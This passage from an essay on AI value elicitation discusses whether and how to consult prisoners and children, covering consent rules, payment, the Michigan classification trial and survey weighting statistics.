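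The same account contains a warning about how people's wishes are combined. Suppose people bargain over the future, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. If 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The other 99 percent would then have reason to give up almost everything to reach an agreement. Thomas Cederborg identified this flaw, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was reason enough to reject random dictatorship as the fallback.

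Real elicitation exercises don't extrapolate anyone's values, so a cruel suggestion is submitted exactly as its author typed it. But they are much less vulnerable to a small hostile group. The group-aware scoring in Huang and colleagues' vote would have stopped a hostile minority from passing its own rule. At worst, a group large enough to register as a separate cluster could have blocked someone else's rule. A sample that included US prisoners in proportion to their share of the population would have about six of them per thousand people, far too few to form such a cluster.

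Yudkowsky worried that an AI which followed each individual's own wishes might find nothing in a six-month-old's mind that wanted to grow up, and might therefore help the infant remain something other than an adult. He had the same worry about people with Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would consider rescue. This was one of his reasons for starting from humanity's combined wishes, which could require a child to grow up before deciding what to become, though he conceded that the moral answer was not obvious. Arbital includes very young children in the scheme because they will live in the future it shapes, because ignoring the living and powerless seems especially unkind, and because their relatives might object.

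Yudkowsky thus included infants without letting their present wishes decide what happens to them. An AI company could do the same for a six-year-old, whose interests matter fully even if her survey answer should not be final.

### Competence and the right to be heard

The competence objection is more practical when applied to older children. Children know less than adults, are easier to lead, and often repeat what a parent or teacher has told them. If a nine-year-old gives her father's opinion, he has in effect answered twice. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) warns more generally that people could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI. Children would be an obvious target. Parents usually care a great deal about their children, so the parents' answers may already protect them. Baum suggested in 2020 that leaving children out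 may not matter very much if their parents have standing.

Parents are weaker stand-ins for their children when their interests conflict. A fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot that she is pregnant, or gay, or frightened of someone at home. The chatbot could encourage her to tell her parents, answer only her question, or refer her to someone else. Many parents would want to know, but some children have good reason not to tell them. Generations also differ in their opinions. Baum observes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so a sample of adults could skew a chatbot's answers on a subject that matters a lot to some teenagers.

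Children also gain competence gradually, not all at once when they reach an age limit. In a study of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) found that the ability to reason in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16, though self-restraint took longer to mature. Answering a survey at one's own pace depends mostly on calm reasoning, so this finding is a good argument for including 16-year-olds on the same terms as adults, but a much weaker one for including 10-year-olds.

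Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989, uses a sliding scale instead of a single threshold. A child who can form her own views has the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and adults must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The UN committee that interprets the convention sets no minimum age, tells governments to presume that a child can form views, and counts play and drawing as ways of expressing them. Children keep this right after a conviction, so it also covers those in detention.

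Article 12 supports giving children a say only if an AI system's values are a matter affecting them, a premise that the UNICEF figures on children's use of AI support. The argument has two limits. First, the convention binds governments, and the United States, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is the only UN member that has not ratified it. In 2021, however, the committee told governments to ensure that providers of digital services engage with children and consider their views when developing products. Second, "due weight" doesn't promise a child's answer the same weight as an adult's, and for a young child it implies less. It does give children a right to serious consideration, which is why the researcher Laura Lundy's model of Article 12 includes an audience and some influence as well as a chance to speak.

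### What rights and experts leave out

Someone who accepts all of this might still think that asking prisoners and children for their views is the wrong way to protect them. Both groups would nearly always lose a vote, prisoners because they are few and children because adults make the rules, but their rights do not depend on their numbers. A firm rule that a model must not help to abuse a child protects every child, including those too young to speak. Paediatricians, prison inspectors and children's lawyers also know more about common dangers than most of the people they protect. A company with a limited budget might do more good by hiring three such experts than by surveying 300 teenagers.

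This is a convincing case against relying on a vote, but a less convincing one against asking people at all, because someone has to work out what rights require. Gabriel notes that the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things and offer little guidance on the rest of what an AI does. He also cites the philosopher Henry Shue's view that rights protect people against standard threats, and that these threats change. People facing a new threat are likely to notice it before a committee does.

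Prisoners have themselves claimed expertise from lived experience. Hames-García interviewed Steven Mangual, who served 14 years in New York prisons and worked there as a health educator and sign-language interpreter. Mangual described a programme designed by prisoners that taught them that "we were the experts in this because we lived it". Neuman makes a related criticism of the veil of ignorance. If people have to forget their race to be impartial, they may also forget what racism does, and a view that seems neutral can be that of people whose circumstances already count as normal.

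Living in a prison gives someone special knowledge of prisons, but probably not of whether a chatbot should use humour. That knowledge is also little reason to consult large numbers of prisoners, since a few good witnesses may reveal a problem as well as a thousand respondents would. Seth Baum points out that anyone who says wider consultation produces better results needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the consultation. For a prison, the standard might be fewer assaults and fewer men held under needless restrictions, which most people would accept.

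Speaking out can also put prisoners at risk. Mangual spent 127 days in solitary confinement, which he believes resulted from his part in a lawsuit. Because of this risk, the rules on consent are at least as important for prisoners as the argument for including them.

### A worked example from Michigan

Michigan's prison system, which holds about 32,000 people, began testing a new way of classifying them on December 1, 2026, at selected men's prisons. WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* reproduces the state's announcement, which says the non-profit technology organisation Recidiviz helped develop the system. Each prisoner has a security level of I, II, IV or V (there is no level III), which determines how freely he can move, how closely staff supervise him and what he can do each day. Men at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education.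 The new system is to update its reviews with real-time data, whereas the old one relied on information staff collected on a schedule.

The department expects the tool to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead reports a goal of cutting the risk of violence by 30 percent, which is a much bolder promise. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the announcement does not explain how the department calculated the figure, what information goes into an assessment, whether staff can overrule it or how anyone will check it for bias. Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI, but the state does not call this tool AI, so its exact nature is unclear.

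Several groups had a chance to influence the Michigan Department of Corrections' trial. The department asked other prison systems for ideas. The officers' union has complained publicly about classification, and its president told News From The States that most assaults would not happen if the department held badly behaved prisoners at the right level. When the department launched the safety initiative that includes the trial, it promised open communication with "our partners and facility staff" (Michigan Department of Corrections, 2026). The announcement of the trial does not mention consulting prisoners.

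Yet prisoners are victims of the violence the system is meant to predict more often than staff are. Michigan recorded 527 assaults on prisoners and 355 on employees in 2025, according to CBS News (2026), although prisoners greatly outnumber staff. Prisoners therefore have a strong interest in accurate predictions, as well as in getting their own level lowered.

Prisoners may know things that officials don't. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, a non-profit, told Daily Press about a young man who stayed in prison past his earliest release date because his file listed him as a gang member. The man knew all along that the label was out of date. When the department looked again, it found that he had not been involved with the gang for years. It removed the label, and he joined a programme and was released. A system that processes data continuously will not correct an entry like that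 unless somebody changes it, and until then it may repeat the mistake more often.

Crampton also said that where a prison mixes levels, staff may treat everyone as high-risk, so a man at level I can live under restrictions that men at his level are not supposed to face. This can happen even when the tool has placed him correctly. Prisoners could probably also predict how people will react to constant scoring. For instance, if every recorded incident can raise a man's level, he may hide an injury to avoid questions about a fight, and the data will then understate the violence.

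Officials could learn some of this from grievance files or from advocates like Crampton. But people usually file grievances after the damage is done, and advocates mostly hear from people who have already found an advocate. Prisoners have an obvious motive to argue for lower levels, and officers for stricter ones. The department has reason to hear both because it can check most of their claims against its own records.

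How to balance missed assaults against men wrongly sent to high security is a question of values that greater accuracy cannot answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 men would commit an assault in the coming year. At one setting, the tool sends 200 men to high security, including 60 of the 100, so 140 men lose freedom and training needlessly. At a stricter setting, it sends 400, including 85 of the 100, so 315 men lose them needlessly. Prisoners suffer from both kinds of error, either by being attacked or by being wrongly held at a high level, so their view of the right balance should count for a lot.

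Prisoners' views should not settle the matter alone, because officers can be hurt too and the department is responsible for everyone in the building. The arguments for consulting prisoners apply fully to a model that a developer sells to prisons, but few of them apply to a general chatbot, where a prisoner's stake is usually small and his experience seldom relevant. Michigan intends to see how the tool performs before deciding on wider use, so it still has time to ask the men being classified.

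## Who can consent to take part, and who must agree on their behalf?

If Michigan asked prisoners about its new classification system, they would be answering the department that sets their security levels. A man hoping to move down a level might doubt that he could refuse, or fear that a blunt answer would harm him. This makes consent difficult in prison even when the questions are harmless. The American rules on research with prisoners are strict because researchers once used prisoners in dangerous medical experiments.

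### How prison research became restricted

From 1951 to 1974, Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, experimented on men in Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia. His sponsors included Johnson & Johnson, Dow Chemical and the US Army, which commissioned tests of hallucinogenic drugs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A brief history of the Holmesburg Prison experiments* (2024). Kligman tested viruses, fungus, asbestos and dioxin, the poisonous component of Agent Orange, on hundreds of prisoners, according to WHYY's *College of Physicians issues ‘long overdue’ apology to Holmesburg Prison experiment survivors*. The prisoners agreed to take part and were paid, but survivors and medical ethicists say the men never gave informed consent.

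After journalists exposed abuses in prison research, Congress set up a National Commission to propose rules for research on human beings. In November 1975, its members met a group of prisoners at the state prison in Jackson, Michigan. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) quotes the group's leader, who told the visitors that the research unit was the only place in the prison where people didn't die, and then asked, "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?"

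Elsewhere, too, nearly all the prisoners who took part in research told the Commission that they did so freely and wanted it to continue. The Commission nevertheless concluded in its 1976 report that prison conditions did not allow a sufficiently voluntary choice. It reasoned that if people regularly accept a bargain they would refuse in better circumstances, respecting them means protecting them from the circumstances that lead them to accept it. It also worried that researchers would choose prisoners because they were easy to find, and so expose them to risks that other people would not accept.

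The Commission's own evidence complicated the second worry. Participants tended to be white and better educated than other prisoners, even in mostly nonwhite prisons, which suggests that research places were sometimes a privilege. The Commission also treated surveys differently from drug trials. For research unrelated to prisoners' health or to prison itself, it wanted a prison to meet 17 standards for living conditions, including working toilets and single cells for those who wanted them. It thought questionnaires about prison life rarely carried any risk and were essential for understanding how prison affects people.

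### What Subpart C requires

In 1978 the federal health department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), turned much of this advice into Subpart C of its research regulations (45 CFR 46), but left out the living standards. Subpart C covers people awaiting trial as well as those serving sentences, and HHS guidance counts juvenile facilities as penal institutions. A detained 16-year-old is therefore both a prisoner and a child under the regulations, and researchers have to satisfy both sets of rules.

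An institutional review board, the committee that checks a study's ethics, must approve the research in advance. At least one member has to be a prisoner or someone with the background to represent prisoners, and most of the other members must have no connection with the prison. The board must find that:

- the risks are ones that volunteers outside prison would accept;
- neither staff nor other prisoners can interfere arbitrarily in choosing participants;
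- participants can understand the information they receive;
- any advantages, compared with ordinary life in that prison, are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks;
- parole boards will ignore participation, and every prisoner knows this beforehand.

The fourth finding limits inducements but does not ban payment. The board compares the reward with what else is available, so a hot meal could be too strong an inducement in a prison with bad food.

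Subpart C also limits what researchers may study. If the risk is minimal, they may study the causes and effects of imprisonment and of criminal behaviour, or prisons as institutions and prisoners as incarcerated people. They may study conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis or addiction, after the department has consulted experts. They may also study practices that are likely to improve participants' health or well-being. A narrow waiver from 2003 also allows some epidemiological research.

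Questions about software that scores parole applications fit the category of prisons as institutions fairly well, but questions about how a chatbot should discuss religion don't obviously fit any category, even though they are no more dangerous. Because Subpart C decides by subject what prisoners can join, it would admit them to exercises on prison technology, where their stake is largest, but keep them out of most general exercises on AI values, even if they badly wanted to contribute.

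### Surveys that lose their exemption

Federal rules exempt most surveys and interviews of adults from full ethical review, for example when nobody can readily identify the participants from their answers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.104* (2020) excludes studies of prisoners from this exemption unless the research aims at a broader population that "only incidentally includes prisoners".

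The exemption favours surveys that reveal almost nothing about prisoners' views. If a federally funded team surveys 1,000 Americans and six of them happen to be in prison, the survey can stay exempt. To measure prisoners' views, the team could oversample them by recruiting 200, but it would then need a board that includes a prisoner or prisoner representative, the findings above and authorisation from HHS.

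Surveys and interviews of children also lose the exemption. According to Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019*, educational tests can keep it, as can observation of public behaviour if the investigators don't join in. A researcher could watch teenagers using chatbots in a public library without full review, but would need a board's approval to ask them what they thought of the answers. Boards can use a faster procedure for studies with minimal risk, though HHS recommends that the whole board meet to review research with prisoners.

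### Whether the rules bind an AI company

Subpart C generally doesn't cover an exercise that a company pays for itself, even if everyone calls it research, because it applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports. A company that calls its exercise "public input" could also argue that it isn't research at all. Federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and the company could say it only wants to improve its product. Huang and colleagues could not easily have said that, because they published their methods and results for other researchers to use.

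Other rules may still apply. A university partner may require its own board to review everything its staff do. NIH's *Research Involving Prisoners* says that state, local and Tribal law and each corrections department's requirements apply as well as the federal ones. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has its own regulation for research in its prisons, whoever funds the work. The regulation forbids incentives for prisoners but allows soft drinks and snacks during the session.

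A company deals mainly with a gatekeeper, a person or body that controls access to possible participants. In a prison, this is usually the governor or the corrections department. The University of Southampton's guidance, *Conducting Ethical Health Research in Prisons* (January 2026), warns researchers not to confuse a prison's permission with ethical review, because prison authorities may look mainly at feasibility and staff time. A governor could approve a session that puts pressure on prisoners, or reject a careful one to avoid being embarrassed by its questions.

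In 2007 the Institute of Medicine's committee recommended extending protection to all research with prisoners, whatever its funding, and judging studies by their risks and benefits instead of by category. HHS has not adopted either change. A company could follow the committee's approach voluntarily. It would take little effort to put a former prisoner on an independent review panel and to get the parole board's written assurance, and the company would not have to copy the restriction on research topics.

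### Parents' permission and children's assent

The corresponding rule for children is Subpart D, which also covers only research that HHS conducts or supports. It normally requires a parent or guardian's permission and the child's assent, which is her own active agreement to take part. Failing to object does not count as assent. The board decides whether the children in a study are able to assent, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. For research with minimal risk, only one parent needs to give permission.

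A child's refusal to take part in a value elicitation exercise should be final. Subpart D lets a board override a refusal only when the research may directly benefit the child in a way not available otherwise, as with an experimental treatment, and asking for a child's opinion of a chatbot offers no such benefit. The harder case is a child who wants to take part when her parent objects. Under Subpart D, the parent's objection normally prevails.

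US online privacy law sets a lower age, 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child younger than that. It applies if the service is aimed at children or the operator actually knows that a user is under 13. COPPA doesn't cover a paper questionnaire in a classroom, but a separate federal law gives parents rights over school surveys on sensitive subjects such as political beliefs, sexual behaviour and family income.

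The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers voiceprints and other biometric identifiers, and bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. Companies also need a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission said that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral. A survey firm that recorded ten-year-olds online and passed the recordings to an AI developer for training would therefore have to get two consents from parents, one for the survey and one for the training.

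Article 8 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent as its legal ground for using their data. By default, children can give that consent alone from age 16, but each member state may lower the age to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13. A company may be able to rely on another legal ground, in which case Article 8 does not require a parent's permission for younger teenagers. That is harder if the company asks about politics, religion or sexuality, because the regulation usually requires explicit consent for such data.

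Companies' terms of service can also limit who takes part. At the end of 2025, OpenAI let people use ChatGPT from age 13, with a parent's permission if they were under 18, while Anthropic required Claude users to be at least 18. Google had begun to offer its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through accounts managed by their parents. These terms matter when a company uses its product to conduct interviews, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2025, but they don't prevent it from visiting a school and asking children questions.

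| Rule | Age at which a young person can agree alone | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Subpart D | Usually 18, depending on state law | Research that HHS conducts or supports |
| COPPA | 13 | Commercial online services aimed at children, or that know a user is under 13 |
| Article 8, EU data protection regulation | 16, or a lower national age down to 13 | Online services offered to children that rely on consent |
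| ChatGPT's terms, end of 2025 | 18; from 13 with a parent's permission | Use of the product |
| Claude's terms, end of 2025 | 18 | Use of the product |

No one chose these ages with value elicitation in mind. In the United States, a 14-year-old can give a commercial website her personal information without a parent's permission, but needs that permission to share her opinions with a federally funded researcher.

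### A 15-year-old in care

Suppose a company asks people how a chatbot should respond when a child says she is afraid of someone at home. A 15-year-old girl in foster care wants to take part. The child welfare agency can't find her mother, who has moved away.

If HHS funds the exercise, the organisers first need to find out who counts as the girl's guardian. Subpart D defines a guardian as the person whom state or local law authorises to consent to the child's general medical care. That is often the agency, sometimes a court and in some places the foster parent. If nobody suitable can sign, the review board can waive permission where requiring it would not reasonably protect the children (Subpart D's example is neglected or abused children), but it must then put another protection in place. Subpart D requires an independent advocate for wards of the state in some riskier studies, and an advocate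 would be sensible here too.

If the company pays for everything itself, Subpart D does not apply, and neither does COPPA, because she is over 13. The company may well be able to interview her without any adult's agreement, unless state law or the agency's rules prevent it. If it ran the interview inside ChatGPT under the 2025 terms, she would need permission from a parent or guardian. She could not take part if it ran the interview inside Claude. In Germany, an online exercise that relied on consent would need her guardian's authorisation, while in Belgium she could consent to the use of her data herself.

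An agency's signature may satisfy the law without protecting a child in its care very well. She might think, for instance, that a chatbot should never pass a child's messages to a caseworker, and the agency is not neutral on that question. It would be better for the agency to permit the session and for an adult from outside the agency to explain the exercise and check that she wants to go ahead. The agency should not see her answers. She also needs to know before she starts that the facilitator will have to report a serious danger, because a promise of complete secrecy would be false. She should be able to discuss an imaginary child without describing her own home.

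### Paying prisoners

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay survey participants through a commercial panel, but a prison may forbid any payment. *Justice, Beneficence, and Respect* (Dodd, Sydes and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute over payment in Australia, where only two of the eight states and territories allow prisoners to receive money for taking part in research. New South Wales lifted its ban in 2023 and permits up to A$100, paid into a prisoner's trust account. The Australian Capital Territory supports payment if its commissioner approves. Victoria forbids payment in any form, even for people on parole, and Tasmania opposes inducements but lets participants enter a prize draw.

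Tasmania's prison service defends its position by arguing, correctly, that a payment can have a much greater effect in prison than outside. If a prison job pays 50 cents an hour, a $40 fee equals 80 hours' pay, and a prisoner who needs money for phone calls may feel that he can't turn it down.

Dodd and colleagues argue that prisoners can make their own decisions, and that paying everyone except them for the same work is exploitative. Australian prison jurors also thought doubts about prisoners' ability to consent were often overstated. In QLS Proctor's *Valuing lived experience of prisoners and their contributions to research*, Dodd adds that Australia's corrections principles, revised in 2025, call for paying prisoners who work, join rehabilitation programmes or study full-time. The Southampton guidance also calls blanket bans on payment unethical, but warns that an ordinary fee may be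 an undue inducement in a prison economy.

Dodd and colleagues recommend paying prisoners what other participants would get, up to A$100, and paying for partial participation so that nobody stays only for the money. They also want officials to say "remuneration" instead of "incentive". That wording may help in negotiations, but it doesn't change how much a prisoner wants the money.

The National Commission had suggested another solution. The sponsor would pay the full outside rate, the prisoner would receive roughly what a prison job pays, and the difference would go to a fund for all prisoners, to the participant's family, or to the participant on release. With a $40 fee for a two-hour session and a prison wage of 50 cents an hour, the prisoner would get $1 at once, and the other $39 would be paid in one of these three ways. The sponsor saves no money by choosing prisoners, and prisoners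 have little immediate temptation to take part for the money. But a prisoner who did the work may see little of the fee, particularly if the difference goes into the common fund.

The argument for paying participants is stronger for an exercise on AI than it was for drug trials. Undue inducement is dangerous mainly because it persuades people to accept harm, and a two-hour discussion about a chatbot should involve little. Refusing to pay also biases the sample, because prisoners who would lose wages by missing a shift are less likely to attend. The Southampton guidance recommends at least replacing such losses. Where a prison forbids all payment, researchers have sent certificates or thank-you letters, or given the money to a charity the participant chose.

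### Adults who need support to decide

Some adults with dementia, an intellectual disability or a brain injury cannot follow an ordinary consent form. Traditionally, a guardian decided for them. In supported decision-making, the person chooses someone to help her understand the options, think about them and communicate her decision, but she still decides for herself. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires governments to provide such support. In 2015, Texas became the first US state to give supported decision-making agreements legal force, and many others have followed.

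The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, requires an organiser to presume that an adult has capacity and to take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she lacks it. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone who can't manage her savings may still be able to decide whether to spend an hour talking about a care-home chatbot. She has capacity for that decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice by any means.

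Suppose the question is whether that chatbot should tell staff when a resident says he has skipped his medicine. A man with an intellectual disability wants to take part, and he picks his sister to help him. She explains the session with pictures, and the organiser asks him to say in his own words what will happen, who will hear his answers and how he can stop. If he gets something wrong, they explain that part again. Researchers have used a similar method, called teach-to-goal, with prisoners. His sister should not answer for him, and the helper should preferably not come from the care home, whose staff have an interest in the result.

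If a person still cannot consent after this help, the Act sets much tighter limits on research. The study must relate to the condition that impairs the person's capacity, or to its treatment, and researchers must be unable to do it as effectively with people who can consent. They must also consult someone who cares for the person, and withdraw any participant who shows signs of objecting. A study of chatbots in dementia care might meet these conditions, but a general survey of AI values would not.

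Contributors to the Southampton guidance could not agree whether researchers should ever include prisoners who lack the capacity to consent. Some thought no safeguard could make up for the coercion around these prisoners. Others replied that excluding them would hide the needs of the most vulnerable people in custody. These contributors would allow observational studies with minimal risk, a clear benefit to prisoners who lack capacity as a group, and a decision-maker independent of the prison. AI developers have little reason to begin with prisoners who lack capacity, since they have not yet consulted those who can decide for themselves.

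### Taking data without asking for views

Prisoners have already contributed to AI models, without anyone asking them how the models should behave. Securus Technologies, which provides phone services in US prisons, began building AI tools from its call recordings in 2023. MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI model trained on prison phone calls* (2025) that the company was testing a model to scan calls, texts and emails for signs of planned crimes. Securus trained one version on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and would not say where it was running the wider pilot, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. Scripps News quoted the company's president as saying the tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". Human agents review what the model flags.

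Securus notifies people on these calls that it is recording them. But agreeing to be recorded does not obviously mean agreeing to have the call used to train AI, and a prisoner who refuses has few other ways to talk to his family. A prisoners' advocate called this "coercive consent" in the MIT Technology Review article. Securus did not directly answer whether prisoners, who pay for the calls, could opt out of having them used for training.

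The practice also affects people outside prison. Futurism's *Collect Call* reports that the recordings come from facilities ranging from local jails to immigration detention centres, and a prisoner's children may be on the line. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) reports that another company, LEO Technologies, launched a tool in July 2026 that identifies who is speaking on prison calls. COPPA now covers voiceprints, but it probably wouldn't protect a ten-year-old who phones her father in prison, because a prison phone service is not aimed at children.

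There may be a good case for monitoring, since some prisoners arrange crimes by phone and the victims have a claim to protection. But a model trained on recorded calls learns how prisoners talk, and the recordings don't show what prisoners think the model should do, such as whether it should flag jokes or calls to a lawyer. To find that out, the company would have to ask them. Subpart C would not stop it from asking if it used its own money, and its contracts with prisons already give it more access than a visiting researcher could expect.

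If an AI conducts a public-input interview, the company gets both the participant's opinion and a recording that it could use for training. Participants should be able to share their opinion without agreeing to let the company train on the recording. In a prison, the two requests should also come at separate times, so that prisoners don't have to give up their voice data to be heard.

### Protection against exclusion

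Many researchers think the protective rules went too far. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1998 estimate that only about 15 percent of US institutions doing clinical research included prisoners, and a survey that found that 22 states banned all biomedical research with prisoners. In 1997, New York had an estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV, and eight of them were in clinical trials. The rest missed a chance of treatment at a time when HIV was often fatal. The Southampton guidance even describes leaving prisoners out of research as selection bias.

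The coercion that worried the National Commission still happens. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2007 that prisoners had become more vulnerable since the 1970s and needed stronger protection. The Southampton guidance describes staff using the threat of isolation, or the promise of a better housing unit, to get prisoners to enrol in studies. Dodd and colleagues, who favour payment, mention pressure from staff and boredom as reasons people take part.

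The figures on exclusion concern medical trials and apply only partly to AI. A prisoner left out of a chatbot survey loses some influence, but not a treatment. The federal rules also don't bind AI companies, so they can't be why those companies have heard from so few prisoners. Relaxing Subpart C would help university teams with federal money, but an AI company could already ask a prison for access.

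The evidence of coercion applies better here, though the danger differs. Men at Holmesburg were harmed by the experiments they agreed to, but a prisoner discussing prison software is more likely to suffer for what he says, for instance if he explains how people avoid the monitoring or criticises an officer by name. A consent form does little to protect him from that, so organisers need to keep staff out of earshot, avoid the prison's recorded phone lines and take the answers out of the building without names on them.

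Organisers can also make refusal hard to detect. They can draw names at random from a housing unit and invite each man to a private room. He can fill in the questionnaire there or sit for twenty minutes and hand back a blank sheet, and the officer at the door won't know which he did.

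## How many participants does a small group need to affect the result?

About 30 prisoners are enough for organisers to hear most common concerns, and about 150 give a usable estimate of what prisoners think. But no realistic number of prisoners will change the result of a vote of the whole adult population unless the organisers count the votes differently.

### Seven people in a thousand

At the end of 2023, US prisons and local jails held 1,852,900 people, or 700 for every 100,000 adults (Gann and Kaeble, 2025, *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2023*). The share has probably changed little since. The jail count in mid-2024 was only about 5,500 lower than a year earlier (Zeng, 2026, *Jail Inmates in 2024*).

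If Huang and colleagues had drawn their 1,002 participants at random from a complete list of US adults, prisoners included, about seven would have been in prison or jail. The number would vary by chance, usually between three and twelve, and about one sample in twelve would contain three prisoners or fewer.

The answers of seven prisoners reveal very little about the views of 1.85 million. The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people asked. It is widest when opinion is evenly split, at about 3 percentage points for all 1,002 participants and 37 points for the seven prisoners. The figure for prisoners is only a rough guide, because the formula works badly for such small numbers. If four of the seven agreed with a statement, an exact calculation puts the true share among prisoners between 18 and 90 percent.

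| Prisoners in the sample | Margin of error | Adults needed to reach that number by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37 points | 1,000 |
| 30 | 18 points | 4,300 |
| 150 | 8 points | 21,400 |
| 600 | 4 points | 85,700 |

These margins assume that organisers pick prisoners one by one from the whole country. In practice they would visit a few prisons, and people in the same prison live under the same governor, phone system and rules, so their answers tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people asked in each prison and ρ measures how alike their answers are. If ρ is 0.05 (an invented but reasonable figure), 150 prisoners from five prisons give only about as much information as 61 picked independently, and the margin grows from 8 points to 13. Spreading the same 150 across fifteen prisons reduces the margin to about 10.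 An organiser with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by visiting more prisons than by interviewing more people in each.

Discovering a concern takes fewer people than measuring how common it is. Suppose one prisoner in ten has noticed that phone-monitoring software mistakes slang for threats. A random group of seven has a 52 percent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9⁷), and a group of 30 has a 96 percent chance, though that person may not speak up.

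### Why weighting cannot fill the gap

Survey companies routinely correct samples by weighting. If young men make up 10 percent of the population but only 5 percent of the sample, the company counts each young man's answer twice. Weighting cannot correct a sample that includes no prisoners, because there are no prisoners' answers to multiply.

Weighting methods assume that everyone in the population had some chance of taking part, as Chen, Li and Wu explain in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples* (2023). The methods still work if people are missing roughly at random, for instance because a large representative panel happened not to include them, but can fail badly if some characteristic rules people out altogether. Chen and colleagues give the examples of people without internet access and young people below an age limit, which closely match prisoners and children.

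An organiser might try to estimate prisoners' views from those of similar people outside prison. By Gann and Kaeble's figures, a sample of 1,002 adults should include about 14 people on probation or parole, some of them recently released. Their opinions of the police may well resemble prisoners' opinions. But many people on probation have never served a sentence in prison, and someone who now owns a phone may feel differently about recorded calls. To check the resemblance, the organiser would have to ask some prisoners. Chen and colleagues also recommend, where feasible, a follow-up survey that includes the people who were out of reach.

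According to the same paper, the error from leaving a group out equals its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its average answer and everyone else's. If 90 percent of prisoners and 40 percent of other adults opposed training AI on recorded phone calls, leaving prisoners out would change the national figure by 0.007 × 50, or about a third of a percentage point. Even if all prisoners disagreed with everyone else, the error could not exceed 0.7 points, well within the survey's 3-point margin of error.

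So a company that only wants a national average can leave out prisoners with almost no effect on the result. But it would not learn about the 50-point gap, which would matter a lot to a developer selling phone-monitoring software. Leaving out children has a larger effect because there are so many of them. In the United Nations figures for 2024, people aged 5 to 17 make up 23 percent of everyone aged five and over, so if their views differed from adults' by 20 points, including them would shift the global result by nearly 5 points.

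Weighting is unreliable even for groups that are present. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy found in 2018 that the best adjustment removed only about 30 percent of the bias in online opt-in samples, according to *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*. The members of a small group who answer a big survey can also be untypical of that group. Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, examined blood donors and crime victims in the Cooperative Election Study, a very large American survey. Men were 53 percent of the survey's donors but 46 percent of donors in blood centres' data, and Black people were 13.5 percent of its crime victims but 26 percent in FBI figures. Prisoners who reached an online survey through a prison tablet would probably be untypical too, since prisons often treat tablets as a privilege.

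### More accuracy, the same influence

The standard way to learn about a small group is oversampling, or recruiting more of its members than a proportional sample would include. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* gives an example from 2016. One Pew survey included 291 Hispanic respondents among 2,254 people. For the next survey, Pew interviewed 543 Hispanic respondents among 2,245 people, or 24 percent of the sample, to study Hispanic opinion more closely. It then reduced the weight of each Hispanic respondent's answers until the group counted for its true share of about 15 percent. The estimates for Hispanic adults became more precise, and the national estimates stayed balanced.

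If the organiser adds 150 prisoners to the 1,002 adults from outside, prisoners make up 13 percent of the people interviewed, and weighting brings them back to 0.7 percent. Each prisoner's answer counts about one twenty-first as much as anyone else's, so all 150 together count for about seven people. The organiser can now estimate prisoners' views to within 8 points, and can distinguish a gap between prisoners and others from chance if it is larger than about 9 points. But the combined result is no more sensitive to prisoners' views than it was with seven of them.

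An organiser could skip the weighting and leave prisoners with 13 percent of the vote, about 19 times their share of the population, but the result would no longer describe the adult public. There may be reasons to do this for a question about prison software, but they are moral reasons, and the organiser should state them. It is usually simpler to publish the prisoners' answers separately and commit in advance to responding if they differ sharply from everyone else's.

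### How seven people could get a veto

A percentage from a survey treats every answer alike, but Huang and colleagues ranked the public's statements by group-aware consensus. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define this score as the product, over all opinion groups, of the estimated chance that a member agrees with the statement:

consensus = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2) × … for every group

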